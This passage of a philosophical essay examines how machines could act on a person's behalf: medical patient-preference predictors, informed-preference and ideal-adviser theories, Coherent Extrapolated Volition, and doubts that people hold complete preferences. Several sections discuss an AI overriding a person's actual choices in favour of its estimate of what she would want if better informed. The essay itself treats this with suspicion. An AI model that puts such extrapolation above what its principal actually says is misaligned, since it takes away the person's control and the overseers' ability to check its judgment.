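If the people closest to a patient are wrong about what the patient would choose about a third of the time, statistics about other people might predict the choice as well. Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a doctor entering a patient's condition and characteristics into a computer to find out what similar people want. For example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease might develop pneumonia. If the computer showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that situation, the doctor would have strong evidence that he would too.

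No such database existed, so they tested a much cruder rule. Published surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of a life in which they can reason, remember and communicate, and that most don't want it otherwise. The rule predicted that every patient agrees with the majority. Where a case described the patient's prospects in words rather than numbers, the rule predicted that the patient would want treatment if the description was positive and refuse it if the description was negative. On the cases from the earlier studies that supplied enough information, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these cases were easier than the ones left out.

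The rule matched the surrogates' accuracy without using any information about the individual patient. This reflects poorly on the surrogates, but it also shows how little an accuracy figure can mean. In one survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that answers "no" for everybody would be right about 75% of these people, which is better than the surrogates' overall average, but wrong about everyone else. Such a rule always fails patients who hold an unusual view, perhaps for religious reasons, and the average conceals this.

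In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP). It would use large surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then use those correlations to predict what a particular patient would want. It could be right about some of the patients the crude rule gets wrong. But critics objected that even an accurate PPP would rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Many people think a court should not give a man a longer sentence because others of his race reoffend more often, even if the statistics are correct. The critics think a doctor likewise fails to respect a patient by withholding treatment because others of the same age and background would refuse it.

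### Predicting from the patient's own records

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to try to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model on material from the patient's own life, such as earlier treatment decisions.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, explains what this involves. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller collection, in this case the patient's emails, posts and other records, which shifts its predictions towards the patterns in them. A doctor could then ask the model which treatment the patient would choose. The hope is that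 a model that has learned to continue the patient's sentences will also predict their choice of treatment, but success at the first task doesn't guarantee success at the second.

When Earp and colleagues replied to their critics in 2026, they had not yet finished their own prototype. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the reply, as did the owner of a company called Patient Preference Predictors. The reply's main medical evidence was a prototype built with other machine-learning methods, whose developers include two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as similar to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Earp and colleagues also cite a study of digital twins, which are language models given one person's data and told to answer as that person would. That study tested mostly survey answers rather than treatment choices.

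In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, in which patients repeatedly chose between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, cost to the patient and limits on the patient's health. Given 28 of a patient's choices, the language model GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with only 5 examples, barely better than guessing, and 64% with 10, after which further examples added little. It was more accurate when the two treatments were clearly different.

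The 50 patients in this test were synthetic, with answers the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later wrote in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of about 70% reflects average choices in data where patients have similar preferences, and that it remains unclear whether language models can capture differences between individuals. If the patients mostly want the same things, a model can score well by learning what patients in general want, as the crude rule did in 2007.

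*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a P4 would work. It tested whether language models could predict how a particular person would allocate a kidney between patients. Giving the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 76% or 82% of the time, depending on the setting, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. The result doesn't rule out a P4, though, because a P4 would be trained further, while these models only received the examples in their instructions.

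Other projects try to get better evidence by asking patients about hard cases while they can still answer. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an agent for planning future care that took people through five situations in which their heart might stop, including a treatable infection and an incurable cancer with one or two years to live. After each round, the researchers added the person's answers to the model's instructions, which imitated training without changing the model. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between people and an early prototype that also learns from scenarios, but doesn't give the number of participants.

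Earp and colleagues want a P4 to support families and doctors, who would stay responsible for the decision. But if families keep to their own view whenever the tool disagrees, they gain nothing from any extra accuracy it has, though leaving them in charge may be right for other reasons.

Researchers also disagree about how accurate a P4 must be. Its proponents first said it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues replied that a tool that might be used to overrule a family, or to settle a quarrel within one, should be demonstrably better than surrogates. Others pointed to the cost of building it and keeping the data safe. Earp and colleagues now concede that the case is strongest if the P4 is much more accurate, but they think one that was only as accurate as surrogates could still relieve families of some of the burden. It would also help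 patients who have nobody to speak for them, since the comparison with surrogates doesn't apply to them.

### Does the machine need the patient's reasons?

The P4 addresses the complaint about group statistics by using the patient's own data, but Starke and Jox argue that this isn't enough, because respecting a patient means following the reasoning behind the patient's preferences. Understanding that reasoning, they say, requires knowing the person for a long time, whereas a language model has only text.

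Earp and colleagues reply that we can respect a wish without understanding it. Suppose a family knows, without knowing why, that Grandpa wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of getting all his faculties back. Knowing what he wants still helps them respect it. Earp and colleagues add that surrogates often predict badly even though they have known the patient for a long time.

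The reply is convincing about Grandpa, because the family already knows what he wants. It is weaker when someone has to predict a person's wishes, because the person's reasons show when a past pattern of choices no longer applies. Suppose that Ana had read the letter about her sister's new job before she sailed. A machine trained only on the fact that Ana turns down homes far from the city would predict that she would refuse the house, while one given the fact that she wanted to live near her sister would predict that she would be interested. So the second view doesn't require the machine to have Ana's reasons, but the machine may need them to predict her choices correctly when circumstances change.

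A P4 could also state reasons for its predictions. Earp and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts John would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. In support, it cites an email John wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. The family can look up the email and decide how much weight it deserves. But they can't tell whether it led the model to its prediction because, as Marchegiani explains, there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular item in the patient's data.

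Starke and Jox also worry that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite one. It would then fail the same people as the crude rule. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, since engineers can choose how strongly the patient's data changes the model, and they think only testing will show whether it can be solved. That seems right, but researchers would have to report results separately for patients with unusual views, because an overall accuracy of 80% wouldn't reveal the problem.

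### Unhelpful without evidence, unnecessary with it?

If John's email is what should persuade the family, why not find it and show it to them? Marchegiani turns this question into a dilemma for the P4. If the patient's records contain evidence of what the patient would want, people can read it for themselves. If they don't, the model can only fill the gap with general patterns, which makes it a PPP that only looks personalized.

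She imagines Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version of the case, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support. Her family would learn more from the original message, because they could see that it was recent and came up in a serious conversation with someone she trusted, context that is lost in fine-tuning.

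In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 still produces an answer that looks just like one based on evidence. It might be right if Alice resembles other people whose tastes and opinions appear in the training data, but critics rejected the PPP for relying on that kind of resemblance. If the model also writes in Alice's style, her family may believe the answer because it sounds like her.

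Alice's case is hardest when the evidence conflicts. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and her messages and posts often repeat this view. Recently she has told a friend in private that she is having doubts, but she still repeats the church's view to her family because she fears their judgment. A P4 would probably repeat the view that appears most often. Giving more weight to recent or private material wouldn't help, because her messages to her friend and to her family are both recent and private.

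Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and source, sorted into those for and against treatment. Alice's family and doctors would then weigh them. This is more transparent than a P4 but more intrusive, because Alice's family would read what she had told her friend in confidence.

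The dilemma is strongest when the evidence consists of statements. Marchegiani counts only the patient's own expressed beliefs, values and commitments as relevant personal evidence, but much of what we know about people comes from many small facts, none of which would settle the matter alone. Alice may never have mentioned life support, yet have spent years refusing help, changing doctors who wouldn't explain things to her, and giving up activities once she could no longer do them well. A retriever might return none of this, or return all of it and leave her family to work out what it means. A predictor could in principle combine these facts into an estimate of what she would choose. Earp and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they say that a P4 should infer a person's "underlying preference structure". So far, nobody has shown that a fine-tuned model can do this for medical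 choices.

Reading the evidence directly may also help less than Marchegiani expects. Surrogates would be the ones weighing Alice's statements, and they predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. In the studies reviewed in 2006, hearing patients state their wishes did not make surrogates more accurate. A retriever might help more because it finds statements that surrogates have forgotten or never heard, but this needs testing too.

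Her point about false confidence is harder to answer. In Ana's case, it would matter whether the machine had found ten relevant facts about her or none, and a bare "accept" would hide the difference. A predictor could show its evidence with its answer, or give no answer when it finds no evidence. That would combine the two proposals but lose the single clear answer that is part of the P4's appeal to distressed families.

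### Prediction and self-determination

Marco Annoni argues that even a perfect prediction of the patient's choice would not preserve the patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves taking part in the decision as well as getting the outcome one would have chosen. Similarly, Ana has not voted if her brother fills in her ballot for her, even if he correctly guesses how she would vote.

In Marchegiani's summary of the exchange, Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than the right outcome, but argue that a P4 stays connected to the patient's own values because it draws on what the patient said and did. Annoni was not persuaded. In his view, the patient must have expressed the preference in a specific act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive (a written instruction about future care), and the attitudes and inclinations that show up in somebody's emails aren't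 decisions about treatment.

Annoni is right that a prediction is not a decision by the patient, but neither is a daughter's guess about her father, and somebody has to decide whether he gets dialysis. Earp and colleagues hold only that the preferences a patient had when he could last decide for himself should carry some weight, which one can accept without claiming that a machine exercises his autonomy for him. So the objection limits what supporters can claim for the P4, but it doesn't give doctors a reason to ignore an accurate prediction when they have nothing better.

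It does give people a reason to make decisions in advance where they can. Funer and Hempeler (2026) accept that predictors might help when a patient has left no guidance, but want more investment in digital tools for planning care and writing directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and suggest that the two approaches could work together. A P4 could draft a directive while the person is still well. Once the person had corrected and approved it, the directive would be their own decision, at least for the situations it covers.

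People could also choose how others decide for them. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that a directive might let a person choose between a surrogate and a statistical predictor. Ana did something similar when she authorised the machine before she sailed. If she told it to do whatever it predicted she would choose, it carries out her decision when it follows its prediction, even though she never considered the house. If she only asked it to look after her affairs, she may not have agreed to that method.

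### Checking a prediction when nobody can ask the patient

Everyone in this debate wants to know how accurate the predictors are, but accuracy is hard to check in the patients they are for. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no record of what the patient wanted, and that nobody can ask while the patient lacks capacity. Only a patient who recovers can say whether the prediction was right, so if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will find out.

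Even then, the patient's answer may not show whether the prediction was right. Surviving a serious illness may change a person's views, so what they say afterwards may not be what they would have said before. The patients who recover are also a biased sample, because someone who would have refused treatment, and didn't get it, is much less likely to be alive to confirm that the machine was right.

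Researchers therefore test predictors on people who can still answer, using imagined illnesses. The accuracy figures above for surrogates and treatment choices all come from hypothetical questions, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the patients were synthetic too. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare predictions made from earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if possible, after they recover. This would be closer to the real situation, but it still couldn't show what an unconscious patient would have said at the time.

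Ana's case is easier, since she will be back in three weeks and can tell the machine what she thinks of its decision. But by then she will have read her sister's letter and seen the survey, and she will know whether she owns a house. Her opinion will still be useful for many purposes, though it won't reliably show what she would have said on the day the offer came.

The tests may also be measuring the wrong thing. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug whenever it was offered, so a perfect predictor of his choices would refuse it for him. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to recommend the drug anyway if taking it fits his deeper values, but a test that compares the tool's answers with his own would count that as an error.

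## Third view: do what the person would want if better informed

A man who refuses an intravenous drug because he is terrified of needles might not thank a machine for refusing it on his behalf while he was unconscious. On the third view, the machine should instead do what he would want if he were better informed.

People already treat each other this way. If a friend is about to drink bleach because she thinks it is water, you stop her, and nobody would say you had overruled her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that she would gain nothing from the marriage.

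People also choose badly when they are tired or hurried, and they often know it. Ana regrets both of the flats she signed for in a rush. One good reason for handing her affairs to a machine is that it can read a survey without getting tired or being rushed by other buyers. If the survey showed that the cellar floods and the machine still paid the asking price because Ana would have, it would repeat the mistake she hoped to avoid.

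### Ideal advisers

Philosophers arrived at this idea by asking what makes something good for a person. A post on the online forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous user crazy88, traces it to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. John Harsanyi's 1982 version also required the person to reason carefully and be in the state of mind that best supports rational choice, which rules out tiredness and hurry.

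These definitions have a problem, because a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self would already know and so would not want to look it up. Likewise, if Ana knew everything about the house, she would have no use for a surveyor.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, something is good for Ana if a fully informed and rational Ana would want the actual Ana, given her position, to want it. The informed Ana doesn't need a survey, but she would want the actual Ana to get one. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk wouldn't, so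 he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Rosati (1995) named such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views.

Railton requires the adviser's information to be vivid as well as complete. Ana can know that the commute would take two hours each way without really knowing what it would be like on a wet February morning.

Railton was defining what is good for a person, while the machine has to find out what Ana would have wished. That may include things that do her no good, such as lending her sister money that will never be repaid. The adviser can answer both questions. The adviser is also still meant to be Ana, which Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, considers a large part of the appeal. If Ana's good depends on something in her, it is easy to see why she should care about it. A machine that bought the house because sea air is healthy could not give her that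 reason to care.

### Extrapolating one person's volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. He wanted a very powerful AI to act on the combined wishes of humankind, but his account starts with one person, Fred. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B.

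Volition, in this sense, is close to informed preference, but Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want if he not only knew more but also thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he hated Steve less. Armstrong uses meta-preferences for a similar purpose.

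A comment on crazy88's post outlines how a machine could work out a person's volition. The machine builds a model that predicts her decisions, separates her values from her beliefs within that model, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The new output is what she would choose if she had the machine's information.

Ana's case shows how this might go. Take the figures used earlier for weekly visits to her sister, and suppose that a flooded cellar would cost her 12 on the same scale. She puts the chance of flooding at 5%, while the surveyor puts it at 90%. Leaving everything else aside, the purchase comes out as follows:

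| Beliefs used | Sister | Cellar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | −7 | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| With the letter | +8 | −0.6 | +7.4 |
| With the letter and the survey | +8 | −10.8 | −2.8 |

With her current beliefs, Ana would not buy at the asking price. She would if she knew about the letter, but not if she also knew about the survey, at least unless the seller repaired the cellar. A machine that took only the letter into account would therefore make a purchase that Ana would reject both on her current beliefs and with all the facts. So a machine that corrects only some of her beliefs may do worse than one that corrects none.

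The difficult step is separating Ana's values from her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of observed behaviour can show how to do this without further assumptions about how she reasons. Acting on the third view therefore requires everything the first view required, plus accurate facts.

Even with the right values and facts, the extrapolation may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses three terms, which he calls ad hoc, for what can go wrong.

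Spread is how unpredictable the result is. For example, there might be a 60% chance that Ana would want the house after thinking it over for a month, and a 40% chance that she would rather stay in her flat, depending on whom she happened to talk to.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a more serious case with the same structure, in which a person will prefer to be unmarried if they marry and married if they don't. Ana's volition would be muddled if she would miss the city after moving and long for the sea if she stayed.

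Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. If you told Ana that the cellar floods, she would agree at once that she shouldn't pay the asking price, so the distance is short. It would be medium if she needed months of study and argument to see that she should never buy any house, even if this then seemed obvious. It would be long if she couldn't make any sense of what her extrapolated self wanted.

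Yudkowsky thinks that a machine facing too much spread and muddle should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He would also give a distant self more power to forbid than to command. If our unimaginably distant selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them. By the same rule, Ana's machine might refuse to sell her grandmother's piano because a distant Ana would object, but it shouldn't buy a piano just because a distant Ana would love one.

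Yudkowsky is much stricter about people. He says a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky relaxes this rule for a machine as powerful as a genie, because he doesn't think it would help Fred by granting a disastrous wish after Fred dismissed its warning. Ana's machine has a bank account and two days to answer an email, so the rule for friends seems to fit it better.

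### When the informed person has become somebody else

A fully informed version of a person may represent the actual person poorly. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He says that the limitations these accounts remove play a fundamental role in how we come to value things (quoted in Murphy 1999). Suppose Ana loves her choir partly because she has never heard it with a trained ear. A version of her who could compare it with every choir in the world might advise her not to go.

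Sobel also suggests that the adviser might view Ana's life as we would view our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that Ana would be better off dead. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate over Sobel's paper, dismisses this as treating the adviser too much like a human being. But the choir example requires only that the adviser's tastes change as she learns more, not that she be depressed or contemptuous.

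Zhuang makes a similar point with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country, has only dull news on the radio, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If David already loves music, it is easy to say that he would want to go if he knew about it. But he may have no feeling for music, and would love it only if he had heard a great deal of it. Zhuang doubts that the enthusiasm of this more experienced David gives the actual David any reason to go to a festival he won't enjoy.

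David Enoch, whom Gwern quotes, asks why anybody should want an idealised adviser. We make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a failing watch may get it wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, if what is good for Ana is whatever she wants, it isn't clear what improving her knowledge would correct. crazy88's post treats extrapolation as a way for a machine to find out what a person values, rather than as a definition of it. That would answer Enoch, but only if Ana already has values for the machine to find.

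In the case of the cellar they are, because Ana already wants a dry house and the survey corrects her false belief that this one would give her what she wants. The same is true of Fred's diamond and the glass of bleach. The adviser who has lost her taste for the choir hasn't corrected a mistake of this sort, because Ana was right about how the choir sounds to her. So the objection doesn't defeat the third view where new facts show Ana how to get what she already wants, but it is strong where they would change what she wants.

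### Comparing lives from the inside

Ana's adviser is also supposed to compare whole lives. Rosati says this requires a bird's-eye perspective, from which the informed person can see what each of her possible lives would be like and desire one above the others. Sobel doubts that anyone could occupy this perspective. He argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A nun and a night-club owner may each need to have lived the other's life to compare the two, but running a night club would change the nun, and she would no longer be the person whose judgment we wanted.

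The best remedy Sobel can find is for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, so she may still be unable to judge it fairly, and the process might drive her insane. Another difficulty is what Sobel calls "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so there is an informed Ana for this year and another for next year, and they may give conflicting advice. The problem of which self should have the final word arises for every view, not only this one.

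Some replies reject Sobel's standard of accuracy. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never be wrong, which nobody demands of ordinary judgments. Gwern also discusses theses by Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa. Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Tupa doubts that knowing what a life feels like is important for evaluating it, so he denies that the adviser needs to take up the viewpoint of each life.

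A reader of Gwern's summary offers a simpler argument. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, anyone can say whose day was better. Gwern replies that solving one easy case doesn't solve the general problem, just as seeing that one computer program will stop doesn't show that you can tell this for every program. This is a fair defence of Sobel, who was attacking a theory of well-being that has to cover every life. But Ana's machine only has to compare the house with the flat, and some comparisons of that kind may be easy.

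crazy88's post proposes a different remedy, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine would simulate many versions of Ana, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another like members of a parliament. No member has to live more than one life, so there is no need for amnesia. A comment on the post by crazy88 and a co-author says that there can't be too many voices, only more than the hardware can model. The post itself admits that none of the members could compare all the lives, and that if most of Ana's possible lives would drive her mad, members picked at random might give her a parliament of the insane. Somebody would also have to decide who gets a seat.

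### The same facts in a different order

If one experience affects how the adviser weighs the next, the order in which she learns things may decide what she ends up wanting. Suppose Ana starts out undecided and has two things to take in. What it would be like to spend her evenings by the sea with her sister counts 3 points in favour of moving, and what it would be like to lose her choir and her friends in the city counts 4 points against. Suppose also that once she leans one way, she gives anything on the other side only half its weight.

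If she considers the evenings by the sea first, she is at +3. Losing the choir then subtracts only 2, which leaves her at +1, so she wants to move. If she considers the choir first, she is at −4. The evenings by the sea then add 1.5, which leaves her at −2.5, so she wants to stay. She ends up knowing the same facts either way, and she could be equally sure of her conclusion.

A defender of the third view can reply that halving the weights is a bias, and that the adviser is supposed to reason without errors. With full weights, Ana ends at −1 in either order and stays in her flat. That reply works if she is ignoring evidence she doesn't like. But she may instead have come to care less about the choir after vividly imagining life by the sea, just as people who move to the country often stop missing the theatre. In that case, it is hard to say what error she has made. Loeb raises a related worry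 that a person's judgments of what is good may keep changing as they learn more.

Another reply is to try every order and act only on the conclusions that come out the same each time. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky recommending something like this for a single extrapolated person. Where the extrapolation could end in several places, he says, the machine should keep acceptable options open and not try to choose between them itself. In Ana's case, every order might lead to the conclusion that she shouldn't pay the asking price for a house with a wet cellar, while only some lead to the conclusion that she should move. The machine could then ask the seller for another month. If the seller refuses, it can't keep both options open, because letting the deadline pass means losing the house.

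### Which Walter would have decided?

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. Phillips and Wendler (2014) note that substituted judgment is commonly taken to mean making the decision the patient would have made if competent, though recent commentators dispute this reading. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that this standard gives the surrogate little or no guidance because it doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient is, the rest of his outlook, or the circumstances in which he decides.

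Suppose Walter, who is 80 and has severe dementia, develops pneumonia, and his daughter has to decide whether he should get antibiotics. At 50, when he was running his own firm, he said he would fight any illness to the end. At 76, newly widowed and in his last months of competence, he wanted no more treatment. For most of his life he did whatever his doctor recommended, and his present doctor recommends the antibiotics.

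Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, lists several ways to complete the standard. Walter's daughter could ask what he would have decided when he was last competent, and refuse the drugs. She could ask what he would have decided at the height of his powers, or what he would characteristically have done, and accept them. Or she could ask what he would have decided if he were well informed and not unduly influenced by anyone, and then she would have to work out whether his refusal at 76 came from grief. All of these questions are about a competent Walter, and more data about him won't tell her which one to ask, even though it might let her answer each one perfectly.

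A more literal-minded objection is that a competent Walter wouldn't have severe dementia, and so would probably want the antibiotics. Broström traces this objection to a 1983 paper by Wierenga and thinks that a few clarifications would deal with it. For instance, the daughter could imagine a competent Walter deciding about the treatment of his later, demented self. But she still wouldn't know whether to imagine him at 50 or at 76.

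The argument also affects predicted choice, though less severely in Ana's case. She is awake and competent on her ship, so the machine can model her as she is and add only a call from somebody. But the details of the call could change her answer. She might say one thing at four in the morning after a night on watch, and another over lunch with a colleague who grew up in the town. The prediction that she would accept the asking price assumed that the caller read out the seller's message and mentioned the deadline, but said nothing about the survey.

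If the caller also read her the survey and her sister's letter, and gave her a week to think, the predicted choice would come very close to her informed preference. So the second and third views differ in how much they add to the imagined call. For Ana, the obvious stopping point on the second view is to add only the offer. There is no such point for an unconscious patient, because nobody can put the question to him without first choosing some other state to imagine him in. Walter's daughter faces this choice, and the designers of a P4 trained on his emails would make it for her when they decided how much weight to give the emails from each period of his life.

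Broström doesn't think a surrogate needs a complete specification. On the account he prefers, we ask what a patient would have decided to show respect for the patient's perspective. That purpose rules out some disrespectful readings of the question and leaves the rest open. This may be enough for a daughter at a bedside, but an engineer still has to specify which version of Walter the machine should imagine.

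### When the machine contradicts every choice

Broström favours imagining the patient under somewhat idealised conditions. He argues that studies which score surrogates by whether their answers match the patient's own therefore cannot show that surrogates are bad at substituted judgment. Suppose a father wrongly believes that dialysis is always permanent, and so tells researchers he would refuse it. His daughter says he would accept it, because she knows he would if he understood. The study counts her answer as an error, although she is right by the idealised standard.

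He is probably right if the standard is an idealised one, but then no study of this design could show that surrogates, or machines, are good at it either. On the third view, a machine could contradict every choice Ana would make and still be acting as she would have wished. It could also be badly wrong about her and blame each disagreement on her ignorance. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, and a machine that made the same claim about Ana would deserve the same suspicion.

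What a better-informed Ana would choose also doesn't automatically have the authority of a choice she actually made. Broström and Johansson argue in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* that the usual reasons for letting people choose for themselves don't seem to apply to choices they never made. One of those reasons is that people are generally the best judges of their own interests, but the machine does the judging when it works out what a better-informed Ana would want.

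When Ana comes home, she can still check the machine's decision by reading the letter and the survey and saying whether she would have made the same offer. Railton's account allows for this kind of learning. Lonnie, for example, may happen to drink some clear liquids, feel better, and gradually come to want them when he is ill. If Ana agrees with the machine after reading the documents, that is good evidence that it extrapolated correctly, though, as with a prediction, what has happened since may influence her answer.

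This check works only when Ana could come to agree fairly soon. If she would need years of experience, her agreement would come too late to be of much use, and if she could never understand the reason, she would never agree. A designer could therefore let the machine depart from her predicted choice only when it could justify doing so to her in a page, citing facts she could verify. Under that limit, the machine would still catch the flooded cellar, but it could not act on a prediction that ten years of reflection would show Ana she belongs by the sea.

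## Fourth view: there is no complete set of preferences to hand over

A machine that acts only on reasons Ana could check still depends on her having a preference once she knows the facts. Sceptics argue that for many choices she wouldn't have one. Suppose that Ana has read the letter and the survey, and the seller has agreed to repair the cellar at a fair price. She now has only to decide whether to live near her sister in a small town or near her choir and her friends in the city. She may have no preference yet. A machine could learn a lot about her by searching her emails, but it couldn't find a decision that she hasn't made.

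This claim is stronger than saying that Ana's preferences are hard to find. If no fact about her now settles what she would want, a complete record of her life wouldn't settle it either. The machine might still predict what she would say on the telephone. But if her answer depended on whether the caller mentioned the sea or the choir first, it wouldn't be a preference she had before the call, even if the machine predicted it correctly.

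There are four separate arguments for this view, and some support it much better than others.

### Too coarse for the details

Vinding argues that an exact description of the world, or even just of the beings in it that matter morally, would take far more information than one brain can hold. So people can only have preferences about rough summaries of the world, and these leave countless present dilemmas unsettled. Future dilemmas are even harder to settle, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially and some involve things nobody has thought of. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no preferences about space colonisation, and Vinding thinks ours give about as little guidance on alien states of consciousness.

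The storage argument is weaker than it seems, because a short rule can rank more cases than anyone could list. If Ana prefers a lower rent, other things being equal, she has a preference between any two rents, including ones she has never seen. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who share much of Vinding's scepticism, point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the world would be huge and give little guidance in new situations.

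So the question is whether people's rules are definite enough to cover new cases. Ana's rule about rent is definite, but it applies only when other things are equal, which they rarely are. It doesn't determine how much extra rent a sea view is worth. Vinding's argument is much more convincing about trade-offs like this than about the number of possible worlds.

He also argues that a little new information can reverse a person's view. He was once a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering. After meeting a modest number of arguments new to him, he became a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering. A machine with a nearly perfect picture of his brain beforehand would still have had to guess at his later view. The example is a good one because classical utilitarianism is about as definite as a person's rules get, and it still didn't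 determine what he would come to want.

A defender of the third view could say that the arguments made Vinding better informed, so the machine should have worked out where they would lead. Vinding replies that we might as well say our ancestors' DNA was "idealised" when it evolved into human DNA. Nothing in the older DNA pointed to human beings in particular, and it would have evolved into something else in other surroundings. The comparison seems fair for a person's whole moral outlook, but not for a plain fact like the flooded cellar.

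Despite his argument, Vinding thinks we can still give machines rough rules that seem best by our coarse values, but that this is the most we can hope for. Ana isn't asking for control of the distant future, so rough rules might serve her quite well.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The second argument doesn't depend on missing details or distant futures. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people simple bets with all the odds and amounts in plain view. Here is one pair:

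| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The riskier bet has an expected value of 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, so the two bets are worth almost the same on average.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet of each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If both answers came from the same preference, the bet a student chose should also have had the higher price. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

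Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. According to a model that Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted to the answers, random slips should have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. But students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4, and the ratings were as high when they later reversed their ranking as when they didn't.

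The students had only imagined playing these bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment with 14 students who played for real money. They made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and the selling procedure gave them a reason to name exactly what each bet was worth to them. Six of them still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes.

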